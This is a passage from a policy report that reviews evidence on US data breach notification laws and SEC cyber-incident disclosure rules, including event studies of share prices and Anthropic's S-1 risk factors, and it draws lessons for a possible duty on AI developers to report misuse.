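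The estimate of the law's effect uses far fewer companies. To avoid spillovers, Murciano-Goroff kept only businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, grocery stores and nursing homes, and dropped the states that border California. That left about 15,000 websites running Apache, a popular free server program. After California's law, the businesses based there ran software that was 0.33 to 0.49 months (about 10 to 15 days) newer than it would otherwise have been, an improvement of 1.7% to 2.7%. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by 6.6% to 7.9%. Murciano-Goroff found no significant effect among companies using Microsoft's server software, but its headers show only major versions, so the data would have missed small security updates.

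An improvement of this size would prevent very few breaches. In Murciano-Goroff's data on hacked websites, software about 2.7 times as old is associated with 19% higher odds of a publicized hack. The paper attributes this increase to a single additional month, but the model uses the logarithm of age. On that basis, making software 2% newer would lower the odds of a hack by about a third of one percent. The link may not be causal, since companies that are careless about updates probably have other weaknesses too.

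California is also the only treated state, which makes the usual standard errors unreliable. Anything else that changed for Californian companies after the law would look like an effect of the law. The sample may also have included the wrong companies, because a restaurant has less customer data to lose than an online retailer.

Other firms responded by encrypting data. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more data in states whose laws exempted firms from notification if the lost data was encrypted.

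Boasiako and Keefe (2021), in *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, compared companies across states and found that they also held more cash after their state passed a law. The result held when they excluded California, which supplied 18% of the observations, and disappeared when they assigned the laws to states at random, as it should if the laws caused the increase. They see the cash as a precaution, because insurance does not cover damage to a company's reputation. Companies that suffered a breach also accumulated cash, raised less outside finance, and cut capital spending and acquisitions.

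This is good evidence that managers took the laws seriously, but it is less clear whether customers gained. A cash reserve helps a company survive a breach but does not prevent one, and a company that cuts its investment after a breach may be cutting security projects too.

### Fifteen years of breach counts

If firms did become more secure, breaches should have fallen. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, tested this with data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects breach reports from state and federal agencies and the press. They counted breaches and exposed records by state and year from 2005 to 2019. They also extended the FTC identity theft comparison to 2019.

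The study found no significant fall in the number or size of breaches. This was also true in separate analyses of hacks, employee errors, earlier years, firms outside the S&P 500 and laws with different features. The study reproduced the previously reported fall in identity theft for 2005 to 2010, but the fall was not significant over the full fifteen years.

The table converts their main estimates into percentages. The last column gives the approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors they report.

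| Outcome | Years | Estimated effect of a law | Effects the data cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 2005–2019 | −4% | −24% to +21% |
| Records exposed | 2005–2019 | +16% | −71% to +356% |
| Identity thefts reported | 2005–2010 | −5% | −9% to −1% |
| Identity thefts reported | 2005–2019 | −3% | −8% to +2% |

Vaaler and Greenwood's intervals are wide enough to include a law that prevented a fifth of all breaches and one that caused a fifth more. They still describe their results as precisely estimated nulls, meaning that the effect is close to zero and that the data are good enough to show it. They can do so because they define a negligible effect generously, which for breach counts is anything under 6.75 breaches per state per year. The database held about 9,000 breaches, or roughly 12 for each state and year in the study, so a law could halve the number of breaches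 in an average state and still count as having no meaningful effect.

The long-run identity theft result does not contradict the earlier one either, because its interval includes 5.7%. Vaaler and Greenwood also estimated the effect on the number of thefts separately for each year after adoption. The estimated reduction was 9% after one year, 22% after four years and 30% after ten, but it was no longer statistically significant after the fifth year. They conclude that the early benefit did not persist. However, the later estimates were no smaller, and they were less certain probably because so few states without a law were left for comparison.

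They also tested laws that set security standards or govern how firms dispose of data, and found no effect. They conclude that state data security law as a whole is toothless. State breach totals may instead be too noisy to show the effect of any law.

### Why a disclosure law raises the count

The most serious weakness in breach counts, which even perfect precision would not fix, is that researchers can count only the breaches that become public, and these laws are meant to make breaches public.

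Suppose firms in one state suffer 100 breaches a year and reveal 30 of them. A new law leads them to improve their security, so breaches fall to 80, but it also makes them reveal 60% of those, which raises the public count to 48. If the count in a neighboring state without a law stays at 30, the difference-in-differences estimate is that the law caused 18 additional breaches a year, when it prevented 20.

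A small rise in disclosure can hide a large drop in breaches. If a law prevented a fifth of all breaches but raised the share that firms disclose from 30% to 37.5%, the number of disclosed breaches would not change. We therefore can't conclude much from an estimate of zero effect on that number unless we know how much the law changed disclosure. The laws probably did increase disclosure, since Nieuwesteeg found in an earlier working paper, cited by Vaaler and Greenwood, that they increased notifications, though firms still reported very few breaches.

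Romanosky and colleagues expected this and thought breach counts were unlikely to be useful. They measured identity theft instead because victims can complain to the FTC whether or not a firm has disclosed a breach.

The bias appears in the other paper by Buckman and colleagues, a preliminary analysis of 2,488 breaches between 2010 and 2016. Organizations that had already suffered one breach had another sooner if their state required notice to the attorney general. Such notice is unlikely to make an organization easier to hack, so it probably gave breaches a better chance of entering the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database, which draws on state records.

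Vaaler and Greenwood tried to remove this problem in several ways. They controlled for nationwide growth in reported breaches, but this does not correct for a rise in disclosure that begins when a particular state adopts its law. They excluded breaches reported through attorneys general, but newspapers, which the database also covers, often report a breach when a firm has to notify 10,000 customers. Their best check uses only health-care breaches, because federal rules require health-care organizations to report these whatever the state law says. But those rules date from 2009, and 45 states had their own laws by the end of that year, so few adoptions were left to study. None of these checks found an effect, which is mildly reassuring but not conclusive.

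### Why the 2023 and 2024 results conflict

A study of individual firms, published in an information-systems journal in 2024, reached the opposite conclusion. It also used difference-in-differences and found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after their state adopted a law. Breaches fell more at firms that relied on sensitive customer data, held more intangible and digital assets, or operated where privacy protection was stricter. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix IT-related weaknesses in their internal controls.

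The difference in samples is probably part of the explanation. Listed companies have to assess and report on their internal controls, so the 2024 result on repaired weaknesses is mostly about them. The 2023 state totals also include hospitals, schools, public agencies and small businesses. A law that leads a large retailer to hire a security chief may have no effect on a restaurant chain, and a state total that includes restaurants, clinics and schools can hide the retailer's response. Murciano-Goroff's finding that larger companies updated their servers more fits this explanation. Vaaler and Greenwood excluded the S&P 500, which tests whether smaller firms responded but not whether the largest ones did.

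Results can also depend on whether a study compares firms or states. A study of firms can compare each firm with its own past and separate firms with a lot of customer data from those with little. In a state total, one enormous breach can outweigh all the others, and the database sometimes assigns all the records lost in such a breach to the state where the company is based, wherever its customers live.

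Vaaler and Greenwood also seem to have the wrong adoption year for several states. They date Florida's law to 2014, Connecticut's and Vermont's to 2012, and Texas's to 2009. Romanosky and colleagues, who took their dates from state legislatures' websites, give 2005 for Florida and Texas, 2006 for Connecticut, and 2007 for Vermont. The later dates probably belong to statutes that replaced or renumbered an earlier law. If so, the 2023 analysis treats Florida as having no law for nine years in which it had one, which pushes the estimated effect toward zero. Three of the eight states that Vaaler and Greenwood date after 2009 already had a law by 2007. Their data also begin in 2005, too late to show breaches in California and the other early adopters before those states had laws.

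The last difference is statistical. When states adopt a law in different years, the standard method also compares new adopters with states that already have a law. If a law takes years to have its full effect, those earlier adopters are still improving, so the new law looks less effective than it is. Vaaler and Greenwood checked for this by breaking down their estimate for exposed records. Comparisons with states that had not yet adopted a law make up only 15% of the weight, and they show a drop of about 78% in exposed records. The other 85% comes from comparisons with states that already had laws, which show increases, so the combined estimate in the table is small and positive.

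The 78% figure is not very reliable because the number of exposed records varies widely from year to year. Vaaler and Greenwood also applied a newer method that avoids the faulty comparisons and found no clear fall, but they used the same adoption dates and breach data.

On balance, the 2024 result is the more informative of the two. A law that makes firms reveal breaches pushes the recorded count up, which can hide a real fall in breaches but can't create the appearance of one. The count would be biased downward only if the laws led firms to look less hard for breaches or to hide more of them. That is possible, since a firm that finds a breach then has to report it, but it fits poorly with firms appointing IT executives and repairing weaknesses. The laws probably reduced breaches somewhat at companies that held a lot of customer data. The evidence is too weak to tell whether they did so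 at other companies.

### Which features of the laws seem to matter

Buckman and colleagues studied whether state breach notification laws affected the number of repeat breaches between 2005 and 2016 at organizations that had already suffered one. They counted a victim's right to sue as a stricter sanction, and exemptions for paper records, encrypted data or harmless breaches as weaker ones. Stricter sanctions reduced repeat breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. The absolute change is small, because organizations averaged only about one repeat breach per 28 years of observation.

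Other studies found less benefit. Romanosky and colleagues found no additional fall in identity theft under stricter laws, including those with a right to sue. Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant effect of that right on breach counts, but their interval runs from a 42% fall to a 119% rise, so the result is weak evidence against the other findings. The 50% may also reflect firms hiding repeat breaches, which would look the same in the data as preventing them. The theory of reporting predicts that a firm facing lawsuits over what it reveals will reveal less. In a 2016 study that Murciano-Goroff cites, Sullivan and Maniff found that laws capping civil penalties lowered identity theft more. One possible reason is that firms notify people sooner if they have less to fear.

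Many of the official penalties were small. In the late 2000s the maximum was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida. Notifying customers and settling with them cost large companies much more. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million for a breach it disclosed in 2007, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

Requiring organizations to notify an attorney general shows no clear benefit. Vaaler and Greenwood found that it had no effect on breaches. Repeat breaches came sooner in states with this requirement, but probably only because of how the data were collected or recorded. Organizations that had to notify credit bureaus went longer before their next breach, but that result is preliminary and comes from the same database. Most states also did little with the notices they received. By mid-2021, only 19 of the 51 jurisdictions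 (the states and the District of Columbia) published an archive of breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood searched these archives for a breach at Volkswagen and Audi's American business that had exposed the data of more than three million people. Several archives didn't list it. Indiana's gave only a date and the number of people affected, while North Dakota's included the company's letters and its lawyers' description of the incident. New Jersey's had a short summary and referred readers to Maine's archive for more.

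Most of these entries were performative, since a customer could not use them to judge whether Volkswagen protected data better or worse than another carmaker. Vaaler and Greenwood propose a national archive, modeled on federal airline delay statistics, with standard entries and grades for how well each firm responded.

The exemption for encrypted data has the most direct evidence, because it named a specific precaution, encryption, and hospitals adopted it. General pressure to improve security led to server updates a week or two earlier.

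### What carries over to AI misuse

Companies with more staff and more sensitive data responded most to breach laws. Frontier developers have a lot of both, so they would probably respond to a duty to disclose misuse as well. They might appoint new executives and improve their controls, but they might also hold more cash and hire more lawyers.

The fall in identity theft is harder to apply to misuse reporting. Vaaler and Greenwood found that identity thefts fell between 2005 and 2010 but breaches did not. Taken at face value, this means the benefit came from victims who froze their credit and watched their accounts, and hardly at all from better security. A misuse report rarely gives potential victims similar ways to protect themselves, so that benefit would not carry over. If breaches did fall but greater openness hid the decline, more of the benefit came from firms, and the case for a duty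 to report misuse is stronger. The existing data cannot show which explanation is right.

A duty to report successful misuse that exempted blocked attempts would reward developers for blocking more, much as breach notification laws rewarded hospitals for encrypting data. But it would also leave police and other developers unaware of near misses.

A duty to disclose AI misuse would face the same measurement problem, and it may be worse. Reported misuse will almost certainly rise when the duty takes effect, and critics will be able to cite the rise as proof that the duty failed. Breach researchers could at least use consumer complaints to the FTC, but AI misuse has no equivalent data series because fraud victims usually cannot tell whether the fraudster used a model.

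Economists will also find it harder to make comparisons. The GDPR took effect in every EU member state at once, on May 25, 2018, which left none to serve as a control. AI developers are few and sell everywhere, so one state's law changes how they treat users in every other state. It might be better to compare developers just above and just below a law's size threshold, or types of misuse that the law covers with types it leaves out. Either comparison would need figures from before the duty begins, drawn from fraud complaints or police files that record whether the offender used AI.

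## Securities disclosure of cyber incidents and how markets responded

Using share prices avoids some of the problems with breach counts, because they show within days how much a disclosure changed a company's value, if at all. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents.

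### What listed companies have to report

When a listed company decides that a cyber incident is material, it has four business days to file a public notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The notice must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response. The decision may come weeks after the company discovers the incident, though the company may not delay it unreasonably. A separate part of the rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires the company to describe in Item 1C of its annual report how it manages cyber risk and which directors and executives are responsible.

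A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. This test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case that Block (2025) quotes in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*.

*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) uses AT&T to show how the requirements differ. In its annual report of February 2024, AT&T warned that cyberattacks "may have a material adverse effect" on its operations, and explained in Item 1C that the board had delegated oversight to its audit committee. On April 19, it learned that someone claimed to have copied its customers' call logs from another company's cloud platform. It did not file an 8-K until July 12, 84 days later, because the Justice Department had twice authorized a delay. The rule allows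 such delays when disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

The stolen records showed whom nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers had called. In the 8-K, AT&T disclosed a theft that customers would certainly have wanted to know about, but wrote that it did not expect a material effect on its finances.

### Attempts to repeal the rule

Banks have campaigned against the rule almost from the start. According to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025), five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC on May 22, 2025, to rescind Item 1.05. They argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reports to the government, and that criminals use the rule to pressure their victims. The second argument has some basis. In November 2023, before the rule had taken effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink,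 a software company it had attacked, had not disclosed the attack.

The same associations tried again on April 10, 2026, asking the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106, or else to narrow them and add safe harbors for forward-looking statements (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). Their timing was good, because SEC Chairman Atkins had ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complains that the regulation produces a great deal of information that nobody considers material, and cites the *TSC* opinion's warning about burying shareholders in such information.

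One idea listed in BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* is to simplify Item 106 so that it does not end up "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices." Supporters of breach notification laws want those laws largely in order to change companies' practices. Securities law has the narrower purpose of helping investors value companies, and its defenders can reasonably object to using it for anything else.

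The rule appears to have survived so far. *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes the SEC's large disclosure proposal of November 2026, which concerns executive pay.

Enforcement has weakened more visibly. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies a total of just under $7 million for misleading investors about intrusions connected to the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies planted malicious code in widely used software. One of them, Unisys, had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that intruders had already got in twice. The SEC had also sued SolarWinds and its head of security, but a judge threw out most of that case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. All of these cases concerned conduct from before the new rule, but they have presumably influenced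 how much companies think they risk by saying too little.

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to measure how investors respond to a disclosure. They estimate what a company's shares would have returned without the news, then subtract that from the actual return to get the abnormal return. Suppose a company's shares normally move one for one with the market, and the market rises by 0.5% on the day of a filing. The expected return is 0.5%. If the shares fall by 1.5%, the abnormal return is −2%, which for a company worth $10 billion is a loss of $200 million relative to the expected value.

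A single abnormal return is weak evidence that a disclosure affected the share price. If the company's shares often move by 2% in a day for other reasons, a fall of that size could be chance. Averaging over 100 unrelated filings cuts the typical chance variation to a tenth of that, 0.2%, so an average abnormal return of −2% would be very hard to explain by chance.

The method also requires that investors did not expect the news. Suppose an attack would reduce a company's value by 5%, and investors already think there is a 40% chance that it has happened. The price has already fallen by 2%, so the announcement lowers it by only the remaining 3%, and the event study understates the damage. If a newspaper broke the story a week before the filing, the study might find no effect.

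An abnormal return measures only what investors expect the incident to cost the company. This includes legal claims and lost customers, but not harm to other people that the company will never have to pay for.

### How share prices moved

Block found 54 Item 1.05 filings, from 36 companies, made up to November 12, 2025. The companies' shares fell by 3.07% on average from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard deviation Block reports, is a fall of about 0.5% to 5.6%.

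Block did not subtract the market's movement from these returns. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained about 45% between December 2023 and November 2025, an average of nearly half a percent every six trading days. Subtracting that gain would make the average fall slightly larger, around 3.5%, if the filings were spread evenly over the two years.

Almost all of the fall came from small companies. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion, which made 24 of the filings, fell by 7.49%. Shares in larger companies, which made 29, rose by 0.43%, roughly in line with the market. Technology companies did no worse than others. On these figures, a large developer could expect little or no fall in its share price after disclosing a cyber incident.

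The contrast between small and large companies is probably real but may be exaggerated. Block appears to have grouped companies by their market value when the data were collected rather than their value before the filing. A company that was worth $2.5 billion and lost a third of its value after an attack would then count as small because of the attack.

The sample also contains fewer incidents than filings. Fifteen companies filed more than once, and Block treats each filing as a separate incident, but companies often file again to update investors on the same one. UnitedHealth, an insurer, seems to have used all three of its filings for the February 2024 attack that shut down its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare. An update usually contains less news than the first notice, and counting it separately makes the results look more certain than they are.

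Older studies have larger samples and adjust for overall market movements. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that share prices fell significantly only when attackers had taken customers' financial information, such as card numbers. In those cases, prices fell by an average of roughly 1% over three days. The lost market value far exceeded the companies' direct costs, such as investigations and settlements, so investors also expected some lasting damage to reputation. Shares in other companies in the same industry fell too.

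All of these figures come from incidents that became public, which are an unrepresentative sample if companies can choose what to disclose. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month the news came out, the disclosed attacks reduced the company's value by about 0.7% and the withheld ones by about 3.6%.

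One explanation is that companies disclose minor attacks and hide serious ones, as the theory of withholding predicts. Another is that investors punish the concealment itself, since a management that hid one attack may be hiding others. The two are hard to separate because nobody can observe what a withheld attack would have cost the company if it had disclosed it. Amir and colleagues favor the first explanation, and estimate that managers disclose once investors think there is about a 40% chance of an attack. If so, voluntary disclosure mostly confirms what investors already suspected. Their sample also excludes attacks that companies hid successfully, which would be the most useful ones to know about.

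### Whether customers left

A fall in a company's share price after a breach reflects investors' forecast of the harm, and researchers can check part of that forecast against what customers did. Hydari, Liang and Telang examined revenue at 302 stores of a retailer after a data breach and found no decline. Shoppers may not have heard about the breach, or may have assumed that their bank would refund any fraud. The nearest alternative store may also have been farther away and no more secure.

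The store data cover one retailer and one breach. Kamiya and colleagues found that sales growth did slow after attackers took financial information from retailers and from large companies. Both results can be true if some breaches drive customers away and others don't, but the store data make it hard to argue that shoppers reliably punish careless companies.

*Do data breaches damage reputation?* (Makridis, 2021), a study of 45 companies, found that brand familiarity rose after breaches, presumably because they put the companies' names in the news. Only the largest breaches clearly harmed a company's reputation. Familiarity is not the same as trust, but a company that expects a week of bad press followed by normal sales has little commercial reason to spend heavily on preventing the next incident.

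AI customers might respond differently to misuse than shoppers do to a data breach, because they have even less reason to leave. A shopper whose card number is stolen is a victim of the breach, but a person who uses a chatbot to write emails loses nothing when a stranger uses it for fraud. The exceptions are customers who object on principle or worry that tighter monitoring will expose their own conversations. Business customers may care more because they have to explain their choice of supplier to their boards.

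### Whether the filings tell investors anything

Price movements can show that investors learned something, but what companies wrote also matters. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Washington, compares 8-K filings with other ways companies disclose breaches, and filings from before the rule with later ones. After the rule took effect, companies became more likely to file an 8-K, and the public learned of breaches far sooner after discovery. Initial filings became shorter and less specific, though more of them discussed materiality and more had follow-ups.

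One would expect roughly this from a short deadline, because a company that has to file before it understands an attack can report little more than that it happened. A vague notice in the first week followed by a detailed one a month later is still better than a single detailed notice after six months, but a vague notice with no follow-up may be worse.

The dissertation also finds that share prices respond more strongly to 8-Ks than to other breach disclosures, even after controlling for incident severity. Its abstract concludes that the rule made disclosure both faster and more informative, but the evidence for faster disclosure is stronger. The difference in market response holds throughout the period studied, so it existed before the rule and cannot by itself show that the rule improved disclosure. Companies may also choose the 8-K for incidents they privately know to be serious in ways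 that a researcher's measure of severity misses. If the rule now leads companies to report less serious incidents on 8-Ks too, the average response to an 8-K could fall even though investors are learning more.

At first, companies used Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, headed "Material Cybersecurity Incidents," to report incidents that they did not call material. In January 2024, Microsoft used it to report that Russian state hackers had read some of its executives' email, and added that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar notice days later. Law firms that tracked the filings found this was common. In a 2024 review by Paul Hastings, fewer than one in ten cyber 8-Ks described a material impact.

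This looks like defensive reporting. Filing too early risks only a little embarrassment, but filing too late may lead to SEC enforcement and a class action. Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, responded in May 2024 by asking companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material. He suggested using Item 8.01, a general heading for "other events", for voluntary notices. According to the law firms' counts, voluntary notices then moved to Item 8.01.

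Gerding's fix took little effort and did not forbid any company from reporting. It restored some meaning to Item 1.05, because investors can now learn something from which item a company files under. It also gives companies some room to play down an incident, since a company that is unsure whether the incident is material can file under Item 8.01 and say that it is still investigating. Block's sample includes filings from before and after the change, so it mixes precautionary notices from early 2024 with later filings that companies had judged more strictly.

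The annual disclosures have had less effect. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analyzed 3,440 Item 1C sections from 2024, the first year in which companies had to write them. The material was new rather than moved from elsewhere in the report, so the rule did increase the amount of disclosure. But they found very little response in share prices, in analysts' questions on earnings calls or in how often people downloaded the filings.

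The length and specificity of the sections varied with company size and litigation risk, and companies tended to resemble their peers. Past cyber incidents, known weaknesses in IT systems and being a technology company made no difference. If the sections described companies' actual exposure to attack, companies that had been hacked should have written something different.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer two defenses of these vague sections. Attackers can read them too, so a company with good security may have sound reasons for not describing it in detail. The lack of a market response may also mean that investors had already learned anything important from 8-Ks and other timely news, and the annual report only confirmed it. Neither defense makes Item 1C informative for investors, but both make the companies look less at fault. The industry experts whose views the study draws on thought Item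 1C mainly helped the companies themselves, because managers had to write down their procedures. A regulator could get the same benefit by requiring written procedures and reading them in private.

### Two readings of a small price drop

Share prices fall only modestly after cyber incidents, except in the case of small companies and hidden attacks. The pessimistic reading is that disclosure does little to discipline companies, since a company can lose millions of customers' records and see its shares fall by a percent or less. The other reading is that investors price the incidents correctly, because most are minor for the company.

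The evidence mostly supports investors' judgment. They react to the theft of financial data and largely ignore other attacks, and they react more strongly when companies tried to hide the attack. The reaction can be severe. Equifax, a credit bureau, lost about a third of its market value in the week after it disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had taken the personal data of more than 140 million people. When researchers examined revenue at the 302 stores, they found no drop that investors could have missed.

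If investors were underestimating the damage, share prices should keep drifting down for months as the costs emerge, and such a drift would be good evidence for the pessimistic reading. Block's window of six trading days is too short to show this, and a longer window would include so much unrelated news that detecting the drift would require a large sample.

Even if investors judge breaches correctly, disclosure may still give companies too little incentive to prevent them. Suppose a breach costs a company $50 million and its customers $500 million in fraud, wasted time and worry. Well-informed investors will deduct $50 million from the company's value. The company then has an incentive to spend up to $50 million to prevent the breach, although prevention would be worth $550 million to society. More detailed filings would not change this, because the share price already reflects the company's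 own loss accurately. The incentive would grow only if the company had to bear more of its customers' losses, through a measure such as liability or a fine.

Market losses may already be enough to discipline small companies. A 7.49% fall is a severe penalty for companies that expect to raise money soon, and it may well tempt some of them to judge their incidents immaterial.

### Why materiality fits misuse poorly

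The gap between a company's own losses and the harm to everyone else is wider when its AI model is misused than when its data is stolen. After a data theft, the company at least has to clean up its own systems. When a customer uses a model to defraud pensioners, the developer's systems work normally, and the customer may even have paid for a subscription.

Item 1.05 would probably not apply in any case. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with a chatbot breaks the terms of use but does not endanger the developer's systems. If misuse were material, the developer might have to disclose it elsewhere, for example under legal proceedings or risk factors. But American securities law does not generally require companies to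 disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that silence violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

Even if Congress filled this gap and required developers to report any material misuse within four business days, the test would still compare the incident with the size of the company. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table uses a fraud of $25.6 million, the size of the AI-assisted scam mentioned at the beginning, on the generous assumption that the developer has to repay all of it. The two smaller developers are invented.

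| Developer's quarterly revenue | Fraud as a share of that revenue | Would a reasonable investor care? |
|---|---|---|
| $17 billion | 0.15% | Hardly |
| $500 million | 5% | Probably |
| $20 million | 128% | Certainly |

The fraud amounts to a little over three hours of Anthropic's revenue. The largest developers have the most users and so presumably the most misuse, but they would report the smallest share of it under a materiality test.

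Near misses are even less likely to count as material to investors. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude, following *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose the owner of a flagged account has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of committing a killing, and a killing would cost the developer $1 billion in damages and lost business. The expected cost is $100,000, which is less than a minute of Anthropic's revenue. No investor would want to read about the account, but it could matter a great deal to police who already had another report on the same person.

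Flagged accounts that are immaterial individually can be material together. Ten thousand accounts with an expected cost of $100,000 each would have a combined expected cost of $1 billion. A materiality test therefore leads developers to describe misuse as a general risk and omit every individual case, although police, victims and other developers can act only on individual cases.

Limited liability makes the mismatch worse for the most serious misuse. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so a disaster that costs the world ten times the developer's value hurts them no more than one that costs exactly that value. A commentary in The State of AI similarly argues that the rules on risk factors assume the worst outcome is financial.

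The best argument for materiality is that the SEC expects companies to consider reputation, customer relationships and the chance of lawsuits as well as financial figures. A developer that sells itself as the safe choice could lose a lot from one notorious case, so it might find a crime material even if the victims' losses were small. But a case becomes notorious only after the harm. OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 would not have interested investors at the time. It might have after the deaths and the lawsuits, but by then it was too late for a warning to help the police prevent the deaths.

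Materiality screens out trivial reports, but in doing so it also screens out most of the useful ones. A duty to report misuse also needs a threshold, but one based on danger to people outside the company.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, is the most detailed example yet of what an AI developer tells investors. A company must file this document before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion the following month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

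The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing were unusually long. Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that they fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

Anthropic was fairly frank about misuse in its S-1. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also acknowledged that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to build chemical or biological weapons. The words "have been" matter because Unisys got into trouble for describing as hypothetical something that had already happened, and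 Anthropic's lawyers will have known that. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so these admissions deserve more trust than the same words in a press release.

The misuse passages in Anthropic's S-1 are far more frank than specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage on the danger of "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". As its example, Anthropic wrote that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, but this refers to AI in general, and a reader could not tell whether the attackers had used Anthropic's model, Claude. None of the misuse passages that Ortutay, Nolan and ABC News quote gives the number of banned accounts or referrals to the police.

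Anthropic had published that kind of detail a month before the filing. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains case studies of people who tried to use Claude for fraud, surveillance, hacking and other harms over the preceding eight months. Anthropic published the report voluntarily, for security specialists and the general public. It may have seen no need to repeat the case studies for investors, since they were already public. Even so, the filing, which was subject to penalties under securities law, was less specific about misuse than the voluntary report.

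In its risk factors, Anthropic told investors that it would suffer if bad actors caused damage with its models or if its safeguards failed to stop them, Ortutay reports. It added that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring on sweeping regulation. Kamiya and colleagues similarly found that a cyberattack on one company lowers the share prices of others in its industry. These spillovers give developers a financial reason to care about misuse of one another's models, and perhaps to warn each other about it, but also to hope that a rival keeps quiet.

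Nolan also quotes Anthropic's warning that the losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. The filing was addressed to investors, as is proper, and for them the warning means that their shares could become worthless. It also means that there might be nobody left to compensate potential victims.

Some investors may care about misuse for its own sake, but they can do little about Anthropic's handling of it beyond selling their shares. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can generally choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This gives its directors a legal reason to consider victims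 of misuse, but it doesn't add to what the company must disclose, because it doesn't change what a reasonable investor would consider important.

The jump in Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading, three and a half weeks after the company had warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", reveals little about how investors judged that warning. A new share has no past returns from which to estimate an expected return, and investors were weighing much more than the risk factors. A better test will come when Anthropic, or another listed developer, first announces a specific, serious and previously unknown case of misuse. If its shares barely move, that will show that investors expect the case to cost the company little, but not how much it harmed anyone else.

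## Too few reports and too many: the record of established reporting systems

Event studies can use only incidents that became public. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) compared US states with different notification laws to estimate how many data breaches never become public.

### Estimating the breaches nobody hears about

Before a breach becomes public, the firm has to detect it and notify someone, and the notice has to reach a newspaper, a website or a public archive. Bisogni and colleagues started with breaches that had already become public, using 1,502 from 2014 and 2015 on a list kept by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit. They grouped these by state and sector and divided the count in each group by the number of firms in it, which gave a rate of reported breaches for, say, hospitals in Ohio.

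They then assumed that a hospital in Ohio is as likely to suffer a breach as a hospital in Maryland. On that assumption, if Maryland's hospitals appear on the list more often, the cause must be Maryland's law or something else the researchers can control for, such as crime or income. In a regression with such controls, reported breaches were 43% higher where the attorney general published firms' notices and 34% higher where firms had to notify credit bureaus. They were 21% lower where firms could stay silent about breaches they judged harmless.

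Suppose a state has the exemption but neither of the other provisions, and 100 breaches there become public. Without the exemption there would be 127 (100 divided by 0.79). Publishing the notices would raise this to 181, and also notifying credit bureaus would raise it to 243. Bisogni and colleagues made this calculation for every state and predicted 1,264 public breaches in 2015. The actual number was 781, so 483 breaches, or 38% of the predicted total, stayed hidden because of gaps in state laws.

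Not all of the missing reports are a loss. If every state allowed the exemption but also adopted the other two provisions, the prediction would fall by 259, to 1,005. Those 259 are breaches that firms could lawfully have judged harmless, and customers may be better off without letters about them.

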